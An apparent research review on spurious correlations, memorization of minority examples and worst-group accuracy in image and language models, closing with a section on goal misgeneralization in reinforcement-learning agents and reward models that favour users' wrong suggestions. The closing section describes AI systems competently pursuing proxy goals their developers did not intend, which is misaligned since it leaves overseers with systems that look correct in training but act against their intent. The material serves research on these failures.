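In the earlier example with 1,000 training points, the core noise had variance 1 and the max-margin classifier misclassified 79% of new minority examples. If pretraining reduced the variance to 0.25, minimizing the same formula for the squared norm would give a core weight of about 1.8 and a spurious weight of about 0.7. The minority error would fall to about 11%, with the same imbalance and the same capacity to memorize. A core-only classifier would have 2% error, so less noisy core features would reduce the reliance on the background but not eliminate it.

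Izmailov and colleagues provide direct evidence that pretraining supplies such features. They kept the features of a ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet and trained a new last layer on a group-balanced set of Waterbirds images. Worst-group accuracy was 88.2%. When they fine-tuned the features on Waterbirds first, it rose to only 92.9%. For a large ConvNeXt pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet, fine-tuning made almost no difference (94.0% without it and 94.3% with it). Many of the Waterbirds species are classes in that version of ImageNet, so Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of whether a method learns good features.

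A ResNet-50 trained from random weights was not competitive on Waterbirds or on a set of satellite photographs. It also did worse than the pretrained models on CelebA, but by much less. This could help explain Pham and colleagues' results. If larger pretrained networks have better features, size should help most where the training set is too small to learn those features from. CelebA has more than 160,000 training images, and hair color is fairly easy to learn. Some people's hair is also on the border between blond and brown, and pretraining can't remove that ambiguity.

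A model can have good features without using them. A linear classifier trained on frozen features still has the bias toward high-variance directions that Holstege and colleagues described, and the background may lie along one of them. An $L_2$ penalty has the same bias, since it penalizes reliance on a direction in inverse proportion to its variance.

### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) showed the difference between having features and using them. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks with ERM, then replaced the last layer with one trained on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from every group. Menon and colleagues had earlier retrained the last layer on the original training data, which Kirichenko and colleagues found less effective.

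| Dataset | ERM, worst group | Last layer retrained, worst group | ERM, average | Last layer retrained, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

A network fine-tuned on Waterbirds with the usual 95% correlation had 73.8% worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images but 93.7% on images of birds against a plain grey background. A network trained only on grey-background images reached 95.5%, so the first network recognized birds nearly as well when the background gave no conflicting signal.

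ImageNet pretraining probably accounts for much of this on Waterbirds. To study networks without pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 or 1, the spurious feature, above a harder image, the core feature. When the top digit agreed with the label on 95% or 99% of the training examples, retraining the last layer could recover the core feature almost as well as training a network without the spurious feature. When the top digit agreed with the label on every training example, the original networks had 0% worst-group accuracy. Retraining the last layer still worked well if the lower image was a digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck.

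Izmailov and colleagues used the same procedure to compare training methods and architectures. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.6% with group DRO and 68.8% with ERM. After last-layer retraining, it was 90.0% with group DRO and 91.1% with ERM, so group DRO's advantage came mainly from how its last layer weighted the features. Weight decay also seemed to act mostly through the last layer. On CelebA, training without weight decay gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest afterwards.

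They then fine-tuned 78 combinations of architecture and pretraining on each of Waterbirds and CelebA. After last-layer retraining, worst-group accuracy rose almost linearly with average accuracy. Before retraining, the relation was much looser. On Waterbirds, many networks had worst-group accuracy of around 20% even though their average accuracies were quite different. On CelebA, a ResNet-101 had the best worst-group accuracy under ERM, 51%, although a much larger ConvNeXt had higher average accuracy. More capable networks contained better core features, but ordinary training didn't always put enough weight on them. The same explanation would fit LaBonte and colleagues' finding that larger models needed balanced classes to do better on the worst group.

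Last-layer retraining depends on held-out data with better group balance than the training set, as Zhang's thesis also suggested. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found no gain over ERM when the two sets had the same balance. Two methods that seemed to work without balanced groups actually balanced them indirectly, by equalizing the classes or by giving more weight to examples the first network got wrong.

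The network must also contain the core feature. According to *Freeze then Train* (2022), ERM learns this feature well only if its noise, the part of the label it can't predict, is much smaller than the spurious feature's noise. If the core feature is noisy, the network may represent it so weakly that amplifying it in the last layer lowers accuracy.

### Vision-language models without task-specific training

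Researchers now often use image models without training them on the task, which is called *zero-shot* classification. A vision-language model such as CLIP learns from images paired with captions, then classifies a new image by comparing it with written descriptions such as "a photo of a sports car". Without a training set for the task, the model has no minority images to memorize, and any spurious correlation comes from the web data used in pretraining.

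Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) ran the largest comparison so far in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, testing 194 public models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters on ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars. The UrbanCars task is to tell city cars from country cars, and the two spurious attributes are the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The first two rows of the table give rank correlations, where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The last row uses models that differ only in size.

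| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change from a larger model, in points | +2.63 | −0.56 | −4.22 |

The apparent benefit of size on CelebA, a correlation of 0.48, disappears in the matched comparisons. The correlation could arise because larger models tend to have more training data and higher image resolution.

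The drop on UrbanCars is weak evidence of harm. Accuracy rose in 12 of the 26 matched comparisons and fell in 13. The comparisons also come from only 11 sets of models, and some models are counted several times. Individual results vary widely. In the SigLIP2 family at a resolution of 256 pixels, worst-group accuracy went from 82.4% to 34.4% to 50.4% as the model grew. Results also depend on the choice of descriptions. Using 80 different phrasings instead of one raised the correlation between size and UrbanCars accuracy from 0.05 to 0.19. On this evidence, making a model larger has no dependable effect on its worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars.

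Model size had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy on cars whose background and second object both matched the label, but only 0.16 when both conflicted with it. The amount of training data correlated about equally with accuracy in the two cases (0.53 and 0.54). Sarridis and colleagues conclude that larger models make better use of context, which helps only when the context matches the label. They also recommend carefully filtered training data. Models trained on one filtered dataset averaged 78.7% on the worst group in UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. But the models also differed in architecture, so filtering may not explain the whole gap.

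The zero-shot SigLIP family averaged 87.0% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, while the ResNet-50 that Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned on CelebA with ERM reached 46.9%. The models are too different for a strict comparison, but much of the failure on CelebA seems to come from training on CelebA itself.

### Larger multimodal models

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested models that answer questions about images. They began with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly and looked for errors caused by a misleading association, such as assuming that a person holding ski poles is skiing. They then generated images with and without the suspected cue, and kept a question if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for at least one of three models. This left 124 spurious patterns, each with one original question and ten synthetic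 versions.

None of the 15 models beat random guessing, which would score 40.7%, on the original questions. The best score was 37.9%. The selection process partly explains this, since every question came from GPT-4o's errors and other models often make similar ones. Two pairs of models allow a comparison of sizes within a family:

| Model | Original questions | Synthetic versions | Ordinary questions |
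|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |

The larger Llama model did better on ordinary questions and worse on misleading ones, but Qwen did not show this pattern. With 124 original questions, the differences amount to eight questions for Llama and five for Qwen, too few to establish a trend. The models are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

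Training made a much larger difference than size. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on synthetic examples of some patterns and tested it on others. Accuracy on the original misleading questions rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. They suggest that models may need shortcuts to perform well on ordinary questions. The model may instead have learned a new shortcut, which is to avoid the answer suggested by the most obvious cue. That answer was usually wrong in the fine-tuning examples, and avoiding it would raise accuracy on misleading questions and lower it on ordinary ones.

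### Language models

A sentence's grammatical form can be a spurious feature. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from several subject areas and gave each type of fact its own grammatical template. For example, statements about countries always had the same sequence of parts of speech. They then tested whether the models could complete a fact when it appeared in a template from another subject area.

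| Instruction-tuned model | Usual template | Template from another domain | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The models also gave the expected answer about 90% of the time when an antonym changed the sentence's meaning but not its grammar. Accuracy on paraphrases rose with model size from 0.53 to 0.84 within a domain, but was 0.44, 0.63 and 0.50 across domains.

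The training data contained no facts in the wrong template, so the test is like Waterbirds without any minority images. It can't show whether a larger model would do better if it had a few counterexamples to learn from. Correlations that models pick up from more varied data can also persist in larger models, as *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found in Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

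Larger models do better on some other tests. When models compare two entities by a numerical attribute, they can rely on the numbers they have learned or on a surface cue, such as how well known each entity is. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), larger models switched between the two more sensibly, relying more on the numbers when the difference was large.

Size can even have opposite effects within one model family. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly language models favour words that have just appeared in their input, relevant or not, using Cerebras-GPT models (111 million to 13 billion parameters) and Pythia models (410 million to 12 billion). The largest models were four times as resistant to false statements in the input as the smallest, but twice as likely to copy arbitrary words from it.

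## Whether memorizing rare examples is harmful or necessary

In several of the mechanisms described so far, a model relies on the spurious feature because it can memorize the exceptions. But *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) proved that on some data a classifier has to memorize rare examples to reach the best possible accuracy.

Feldman measures how much a training procedure memorizes example $i$ by comparing models trained with and without it:

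$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i\mid\text{trained on }S]-\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i\mid\text{trained on }S\text{ without }i].$$

Here $S$ is the training set, $h$ is the trained model, and the probabilities are over the randomness in training. A value near 1 means the model gets the example right only if it was trained on that example. This definition is broader than the one used so far, because it includes cases where fitting the example can also help the model on similar unseen examples. A model that learns to recognize kingfishers from a single photograph has memorized that photograph in Feldman's sense.

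### What it costs to ignore a rare example

The theory divides the inputs into subpopulations, such as one species of bird photographed from one angle. All members of a subpopulation have the same label. The learner knows the general spread of frequencies but not how common any particular subpopulation is. A *singleton* is the only training example from its subpopulation. In its simplest form, the theorem states that for every learning algorithm

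$$\text{error}\ \ge\ \text{best achievable error}+\tau_1\times(\text{singletons misclassified}),$$

where all three quantities are expected values. The factor $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once among $n$ training examples:

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb E[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb E[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}.$$

The average is over the possible frequencies $\alpha$ of a subpopulation.

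Suppose a training set has 1,000 images and two possible labels, and the learner can only guess the label of a subpopulation it hasn't seen. Half of all images come from 500 uncommon subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000. The other half come from 500,000 very rare ones, each with a frequency of 1 in a million. The training set will contain about 184 images that are the only example of an uncommon subpopulation, and about 500 that are the only example of a very rare one.

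Memorizing the 500 very rare singletons is almost useless, because their subpopulations make up only 0.05% of future images. The other 184 singletons come from subpopulations that make up 18.4%. The learner can't tell the two kinds of singleton apart, so it has to memorize all 684 to avoid losing accuracy on the more common subpopulations. If it guesses on future images from all these subpopulations instead, it gets about half of them wrong and loses 9.2 percentage points of accuracy.

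The result depends on many subpopulations having a frequency near $1/n$. If the 500 uncommon subpopulations were instead ten common ones, each with 5% of the images, the training set would still have about 500 singletons, but guessing on them would lower accuracy by only 0.025 points.

Feldman also calculates the added error for a Zipf distribution, where the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 subpopulations, 50,000 examples and ten classes, about 17% of the examples are singletons. A learner that doesn't fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of 15%.

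When labels contain mistakes, fitting a singleton is still the best policy as long as its recorded label is the most likely one. The benefit shrinks as the labels get less reliable. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorizing can lower accuracy when the noise rate is high, and that the theory may not apply to typical datasets.

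### Removing memorized examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on photographs. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes, and 2,000 on ImageNet. Each network saw a random 70% of the training set. For every training image, they compared the networks that had seen it with those that hadn't to calculate its memorization value and its influence on each test image.

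About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorization value of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6 points.

They then looked for memorized training images that raised accuracy on a particular test image of the same class by at least 15 points. On CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 such pairs, which involved 888 test images. Of those test images, 774 depended this strongly on only one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs had the following effect, averaged over 100 runs:

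| CIFAR-100 test images | Full training set | High-influence images removed |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 influenced images | 72.14% | 45.38% |

The 888 images account for nearly all of the overall loss, as the theory predicts. Some of the effect comes from near-duplicates in the training and test sets, which are a flaw in the dataset. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed similar-looking objects in unrelated photographs.

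Removing an image removes everything a network could have learned from it, including features the image shares with many others. Differential privacy limits memorization more directly, by guaranteeing that no single example can change the trained model much. Feldman cites work in which private training reached 82.7% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8% without privacy, and other work in which accuracy fell most for under-represented groups. Private training also adds noise, so the limit on memorization may not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

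### Memorization as a substitute for the core feature

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) studies a case where memorization does harm. Its linear task resembles that of Puli and colleagues, with a core feature that predicts the label perfectly and a majority group that makes up 90% of the data. The spurious feature has five times the scale of the core feature, and only some runs include noise features.

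Without noise features, the model first learned the spurious feature and then had to use the core feature to fit the minority examples. It classified new data from both groups correctly. With noise features, it used the noise to fit the minority training examples and failed on new minority examples.

Once memorization has given the minority examples large margins, they contribute little to the gradient, so little pressure remains to learn the core feature.

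Their theorem concerns logistic regression with an $L_2$ penalty $\lambda$. It lets $\lambda$ go to zero and the number of examples $n$ go to infinity, with $\lambda\sqrt n$ also going to infinity, and assumes a majority share above 50.1%. If the noise features vanish, the classifier's answer on a new example matches the label with probability approaching 1. If they don't, its answer matches the spurious attribute instead, provided that

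$$d\gg\log n\qquad\text{and}\qquad\gamma\gg\sigma_\epsilon\sqrt{d/m}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of noise features, $\sigma_\epsilon$ is their standard deviation, $\gamma$ is the scale of the spurious feature, and $m$ is the number of majority examples.

The first condition seems too weak because it omits a factor of $k$, the number of minority examples. The last step of the proof uses Puli and colleagues' theorem, which requires $d$ to be at least a constant times $k\log(3n)$. In their task with 1,000 examples, $\log n$ is about 7, so 100 dimensions is much larger than $\log n$. But 100 dimensions are too few to separate the data without the core feature, so the max-margin classifier would use that feature alone. The argument works only if the model has enough noise features to memorize the minority.

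### Good, bad and ugly memorization

Bayat and colleagues distinguish three kinds of memorization and don't claim that it is always harmful. They use a regression task in which the target is a function of one core feature plus label noise. They trained every model until its loss was below $10^{-6}$ and varied only the strength of the example-specific features.

With weak example-specific features, the model learned the true function and used those features to fit the label noise. Its output spiked sharply at each training point but was accurate elsewhere. This is "good" memorization. With features ten times as strong, the model learned the function only partly and fitted the rest through the example-specific features, which is "bad" memorization. With no such features, the model could fit the noisy labels only by distorting the function itself, which made its predictions between the training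 points very inaccurate. This is "ugly" memorization.

The "good" kind of memorization in this task is harmless but not useful, since the spikes don't improve predictions on any new input. But in Feldman and Zhang's experiments, memorizing photographs made the networks more accurate on similar test photographs.

### A training method based on held-out mistakes

If memorization hides a model's failure on the minority, its predictions on images it hasn't trained on should reveal that failure. Bayat and colleagues turned this idea into *memorization-aware training*, or MAT. They first train two networks on different halves of the data and use each to predict the labels of the other half. A third network then trains on all the data with the loss

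$$\ell\big(\mathrm{softmax}(f(x)+\log\bar p(\cdot\mid x)),\,y\big),$$

where $\bar p$ contains the held-out probabilities after calibration. Suppose the held-out prediction gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 10%. The added term lowers the example's margin by $\ln 9$, or 2.2, so the third network has to work harder on it. A probability of 90% raises the margin by the same amount.

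The table shows worst-group test accuracy for methods without access to group labels. The method in the middle column infers the groups from the same kind of held-out mistakes, then trains with group DRO.

| Dataset | ERM | Inferred groups and group DRO | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 54.3% | 89.1% | 89.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.1% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 67.2% | 72.2% | 68.1% |

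MAT did better than ERM on all four datasets. Compared with the method in the middle column, which emphasizes the same examples in a different way, MAT did about the same on three datasets and worse on the fourth. Held-out mistakes are clearly a good way to find minority examples. But since the other method did at least as well, the results don't show that MAT works by reducing memorization.

MAT's correction is also a fixed offset, which should lose its effect if training continues until the margins are large. In a small simulation by Bayat and colleagues, a shift did change the final classifier, but that shift grew with the norm of the weights, unlike MAT's. In the experiments on real data, they chose when to stop training based on validation accuracy, so the offset probably still had an effect.

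Bayat and colleagues also estimated each Waterbirds training image's influence on its own prediction, using a fast approximation called TRAK. Under ERM, these self-influence scores were higher for the minority groups. Group DRO lowered the scores somewhat for waterbirds on land, while MAT lowered them overall and made them similar across groups. They interpret this as evidence that memorization limits generalization.

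But self-influence is closely tied to accuracy. Averaged over a group, Feldman's memorization value is roughly the group's training accuracy minus its test accuracy, because an image left out of training is in effect a test image. Sagawa and colleagues' widest CelebA networks correctly classified every blond man in the training set but fewer than 40% of those in the test set, so the average value for blond men must have been above 0.6. Any method that raises a group's test accuracy without changing its training accuracy will lower the group's average value. The Waterbirds measurements may therefore mostly reflect the accuracy results.

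### Which exceptions need memorizing

Both theories are compatible with a classifier that gets every minority training example right, so the question is whether it can do so without memorizing them. Feldman's case for memorization depends on examples whose labels the learner can't predict from the rest of the training set. A waterbird on land is an exception only to a rule based on the background. A learner can usually predict its label from the other examples, because the Waterbirds training set has 1,057 waterbirds on water and the birds look much the same on either background. Kirichenko and colleagues' tests with plain grey backgrounds also showed that the bird alone is usually enough to predict the label.

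Whether memorization helps also depends on which details the model memorizes. Feldman extends the theorem beyond single points by assuming that a model's prediction on one member of a subpopulation tends to match its predictions on the others. But in Sagawa and colleagues' linear model, each example's noise vector is unrelated to the others, so memorizing an example through its noise can't help the model predict new ones.

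A photograph can have both a rare subject and an unusual background. If the training set has only one photograph of a duck species, and that duck is standing in a forest, memorizing its plumage would help the model recognize other ducks of that species, but memorizing the leaves behind it would not. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

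The two theories also use different measures of success. Feldman assumes that the test data have the same frequencies as the training data, so the value of fitting a subpopulation depends on how common it is. But worst-group accuracy can fall to zero because of a group as small as the waterbirds on land.

The experiment by You and colleagues comes closer to removing memorization itself. When they removed a few channels from a Waterbirds network, minority test accuracy stayed relatively stable, but that network was far from fitting its training data.

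### Choosing training data by difficulty

Researchers also use memorization and difficulty scores to select a *coreset*, a small part of a dataset used for training. EL2N, a common score associated with *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021), measures the distance between a model's predicted probabilities and the true label. A high score may indicate a mislabelled example or a useful rare one, and *SoK* (2023), a review of memorization research, explains that a learner can't statistically distinguish the two during training. In data with a spurious attribute, such as an image's background, a high score may instead mean only that the attribute conflicts with the label.

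Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested five scores on ten datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy on five of the datasets after training on 40% of the data, selected by EL2N or at random. MetaShift is another collection of photographs with misleading backgrounds.

| Dataset | Random | Hardest | Easiest |
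|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| MetaShift | 73.8% | 78.5% | 58.6% |
| CelebA | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% |
| MultiNLI | 60.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| CivilComments | 77.4% | 63.0% | 43.2% |

Keeping the hardest examples was better than random selection on six of the ten datasets, equal on one and worse on three. On CelebA, keeping the easiest examples was best by a wide margin, possibly because many of its hard images show hair on the border between blond and brown.

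Hard examples were also a poor choice for very small coresets, even though selecting them weakened the spurious correlation. Dharmasiri and colleagues compared coresets with the same number of images from each group on Waterbirds and one version of UrbanCars. When they chose the hardest images within each group, worst-group accuracy was similar to or lower than when they chose at random. Leaving out the hardest 3% of the dataset helped when keeping them had led to very low worst-group accuracy, such as with coresets of 2% and 5% on Waterbirds. This may be unnecessary with more data. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, dropping the highest-scoring examples did not improve a network trained on half of CIFAR-10.

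Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) likewise found in *DROP* that existing methods for discarding data can produce highly biased classifiers. A single score can't show whether an image is hard to learn because of the bird or because of a misleading background. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* therefore uses two scores, both based on the average loss during training, which takes little compute and serves as a stand-in for Feldman's memorization value. The first score comes from a network trained to exaggerate the spurious correlation, and the second from a network trained to learn what the first one missed.

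The method first selects examples that the spurious feature doesn't explain, which are mostly minority examples, and then fills the remaining places with examples that the feature does explain. For larger coresets, it leaves out those whose core feature is hard to learn, while for small ones it samples across all levels of core difficulty to keep the data varied. The table gives worst-group accuracy after ordinary training on 10% of the data.

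| Dataset | Random | Hardest by EL2N | Two scores | Balanced with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.2% | 88.1% | 91.9% | 92.7% |
| Colored MNIST | 1.8% | 52.7% | 83.4% | 71.7% |
| MetaShift | 66.0% | 35.2% | 79.4% | 70.1% |
| UrbanCars, background only | 51.1% | 28.5% | 84.3% | 84.0% |

The two-score method came close to group balancing on Waterbirds and matched or exceeded it on the other three datasets, without using group labels.

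Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, instead identifies minority examples after training. Applying a fixed perturbation to the inputs changed the network's predictions on these examples far more often than on the majority. Using these changes to rebalance the data raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels. Kumar attributes the sensitivity to the network fitting minority images through fragile details of each one. However, predictions on images that are merely close to the decision boundary would also change easily.

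Leaving out majority examples whose core feature is hard to learn is consistent with the earlier theory. In the earlier training set of 1,000 examples, doing so would cut the number of exceptions to the core rule from about 159 to 8, well below the spurious rule's 50. Mulchandani and Kim (2025) found in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* that even a small number of examples with a simple spurious feature and a complex core feature can make a network rely mainly on the spurious one.

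Some of those hard majority examples may also be the only ones of their kind, such as a dataset's only photograph of a rare waterbird, taken on water. Feldman's theorem implies that discarding them would then lower accuracy on similar birds. Worst-group accuracy might not show this loss, because the four Waterbirds groups don't distinguish between species.

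## What these results suggest about proxy goals in large AI systems

A classifier that has learned to detect water instead of waterbirds mislabels some photographs. Some AI safety researchers worry about a similar mistake in systems that choose actions, because such a system might work competently toward something its developers did not intend. The classifier results suggest one way this could happen:

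1. A simpler goal leads to the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training situations.
2. A large model learns the right behaviour in the remaining situations one at a time, by memorizing them.
3. The model's training performance then looks perfect.
4. With no errors left to correct, training has little reason to push the model toward the intended goal.

In new situations where the two goals conflict, the model would follow the simpler one. This argument is an extrapolation. Experiments on game-playing agents and language models support parts of it, but several of them suggest that a model can come to follow the simpler goal without memorization.

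### Proxy goals and the coin experiment

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a *proxy goal* as one that calls for similar behaviour to the true goal in most training situations but radically different behaviour in some new ones. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system keeps its abilities in new situations but uses them to pursue a proxy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes this from *goal misspecification*, where the goal people give the system imperfectly reflects what they want.

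The best-known example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained an agent to play a video game called CoinRun using reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for its actions. In training, the agent had to avoid obstacles and reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. When they made the end wall passable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

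This training set had no exceptions to memorize. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough. But in a maze where the reward was cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept using location as a proxy until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

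### When exceptions are rare

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied what happens when training includes a few levels that distinguish the proxy from the true goal. Suppose the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and these levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses no reward on the other levels, so its average reward is within $\alpha$ of the best possible. If $\alpha$ is 1%, training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average reward could produce this agent.

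The theorem shows that training could end there, but doesn't show that it will. The agent in the proof also fails on the exceptions instead of memorizing them, so its training performance is slightly below perfect.

Their experiments used mazes in which a mouse looks for cheese or opens chests. With standard training, agents pursued the proxy until exceptions made up about 10% of levels in two environments and about 1% in the third. Standard training generated new levels at every iteration, so the agents had little opportunity to memorize them. The agents probably ignored the exceptions because failing on them reduced their reward so little.

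A method that chooses levels with high *regret*, the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward, usually worked better. Like group DRO, it concentrates on the cases where the model does badly. In one environment it prevented the failure even when only 1% of levels were exceptions, but in another, poor estimates of regret made one version worse than standard training. The method also needs correct rewards on the exceptions. If an agent memorized every available level, its regret would be zero, and the method would presumably lose its effect, as group DRO does.

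### Goals that persist from earlier training

Large AI systems are trained in several stages, so a later stage might correct a proxy goal learned in an earlier one. Brown and Young (2026) tested this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, and then trained some of them to reach a different object. When the agents could choose between two objects, a single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. This suggests the agents' preferences were fairly coherent, although training had never required them to choose between objects.

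Features of the first goal kept their value after the second stage. If both goals shared a feature, the agent also learned less about the new goal. In a simplified example of Brown and Young's model of this process, an object's value is the sum of the values of its color and shape, and training raises both equally until the total is 1. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 0.5 each. A red ring then starts at 0.5, so training on it adds only 0.25 each to red and ring. The agent now values the red ring at 1 and the red cross at 1.25, so it still prefers its old goal.

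The order of the stages explained only a small part of the variation in preferences. The proxy an agent learns may also depend on details of the setup. Brown and Young's agents generally relied more on shape than color, but an agent in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes chose color over shape 89% of the time.

### Correlations in language models' post-training data

*Post-training* turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. Developers usually combine many small datasets for this, each meant to teach one behaviour. According to *Chunky Post-Training*, a model can learn to produce a behaviour in response to incidental features of the dataset that taught it.

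The researchers traced several such cases in Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded questions with code that nobody requested. About 250 other examples correct questions that credit an invention to the wrong person, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 learned to reject correct credits too, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

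To test whether the data caused this, they trained models on different numbers of these examples. Using fewer of them, or adding examples that accept true inventions, made the models reject true facts less often. The models still rejected more than 90% of false claims.

Some learned correlations also lowered benchmark scores. In one mathematics dataset, 23% of the prompts contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. About 65% of the answers in that dataset used a Python library that Tülu 3 cannot run. When the researchers added LaTeX to other problems without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used the library 50% more often and its accuracy fell, because it often made up wrong results. This behaviour persisted through reinforcement learning on mathematics. In the cases they tracked, later training stages sometimes strengthened or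 weakened a correlation but generally did not remove it.

They also compared the versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which share the same fine-tuning examples. They measured three correlations:

- questions in Malay or Indonesian and short answers
- the phrase "Write a Python function" and code with no introduction
- a character's backstory in a mathematics problem and a particular solution format

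Models of all three sizes had learned all three correlations. The smallest model was the most consistently affected, and there was no clear trend with size. Scaling up didn't remove these correlations, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that it makes them worse.

The invention experiment also gives little support to the idea that the model memorizes exceptions. If it had only memorized the added examples of true inventions, its answers about other true inventions would not have improved. A simpler explanation is that the original data did not show the model when a correction was appropriate.

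An automated search found similar failures in commercial models from 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, denied that 5 + 8 = 13 and then gave 13 as the correct answer. The failure rates measure how well the search worked, not how often users would see such answers. Adding the published system prompts to Claude models greatly reduced their failure rates.

### Spurious cues in reward models

Developers often train a *reward model* on pairs of answers where people preferred one over the other, and then use its scores to train a language model. Choosing between two answers is close to classification, so the theory of spurious features applies more directly to a reward model than to an agent.

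Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. One test added a user's suggested answer to questions that the reward model got right without it. Ideally, the model would never favour a wrong suggestion and always favour a correct one.

| Reward model | Favours a wrong suggestion | Favours a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
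| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8 billion | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | 30.8% | 89.3% |

The larger Skywork-Qwen model did better in both columns, but this is only one pair of models, and each was tested on the questions it could answer. The reward models also penalized expressions of doubt, with accuracy falling by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with one.

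Correcting one bias in a model can create another. The older DeBERTa model favoured long answers. Developers tried to remove this preference from several newer models, but those models penalized long answers even when they were correct. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also reports lower scores for longer mathematical answers. In a separate test in that paper, adding a meaningless prefix to some answers reduced a standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points on familiar data and 5.8 points on new data.

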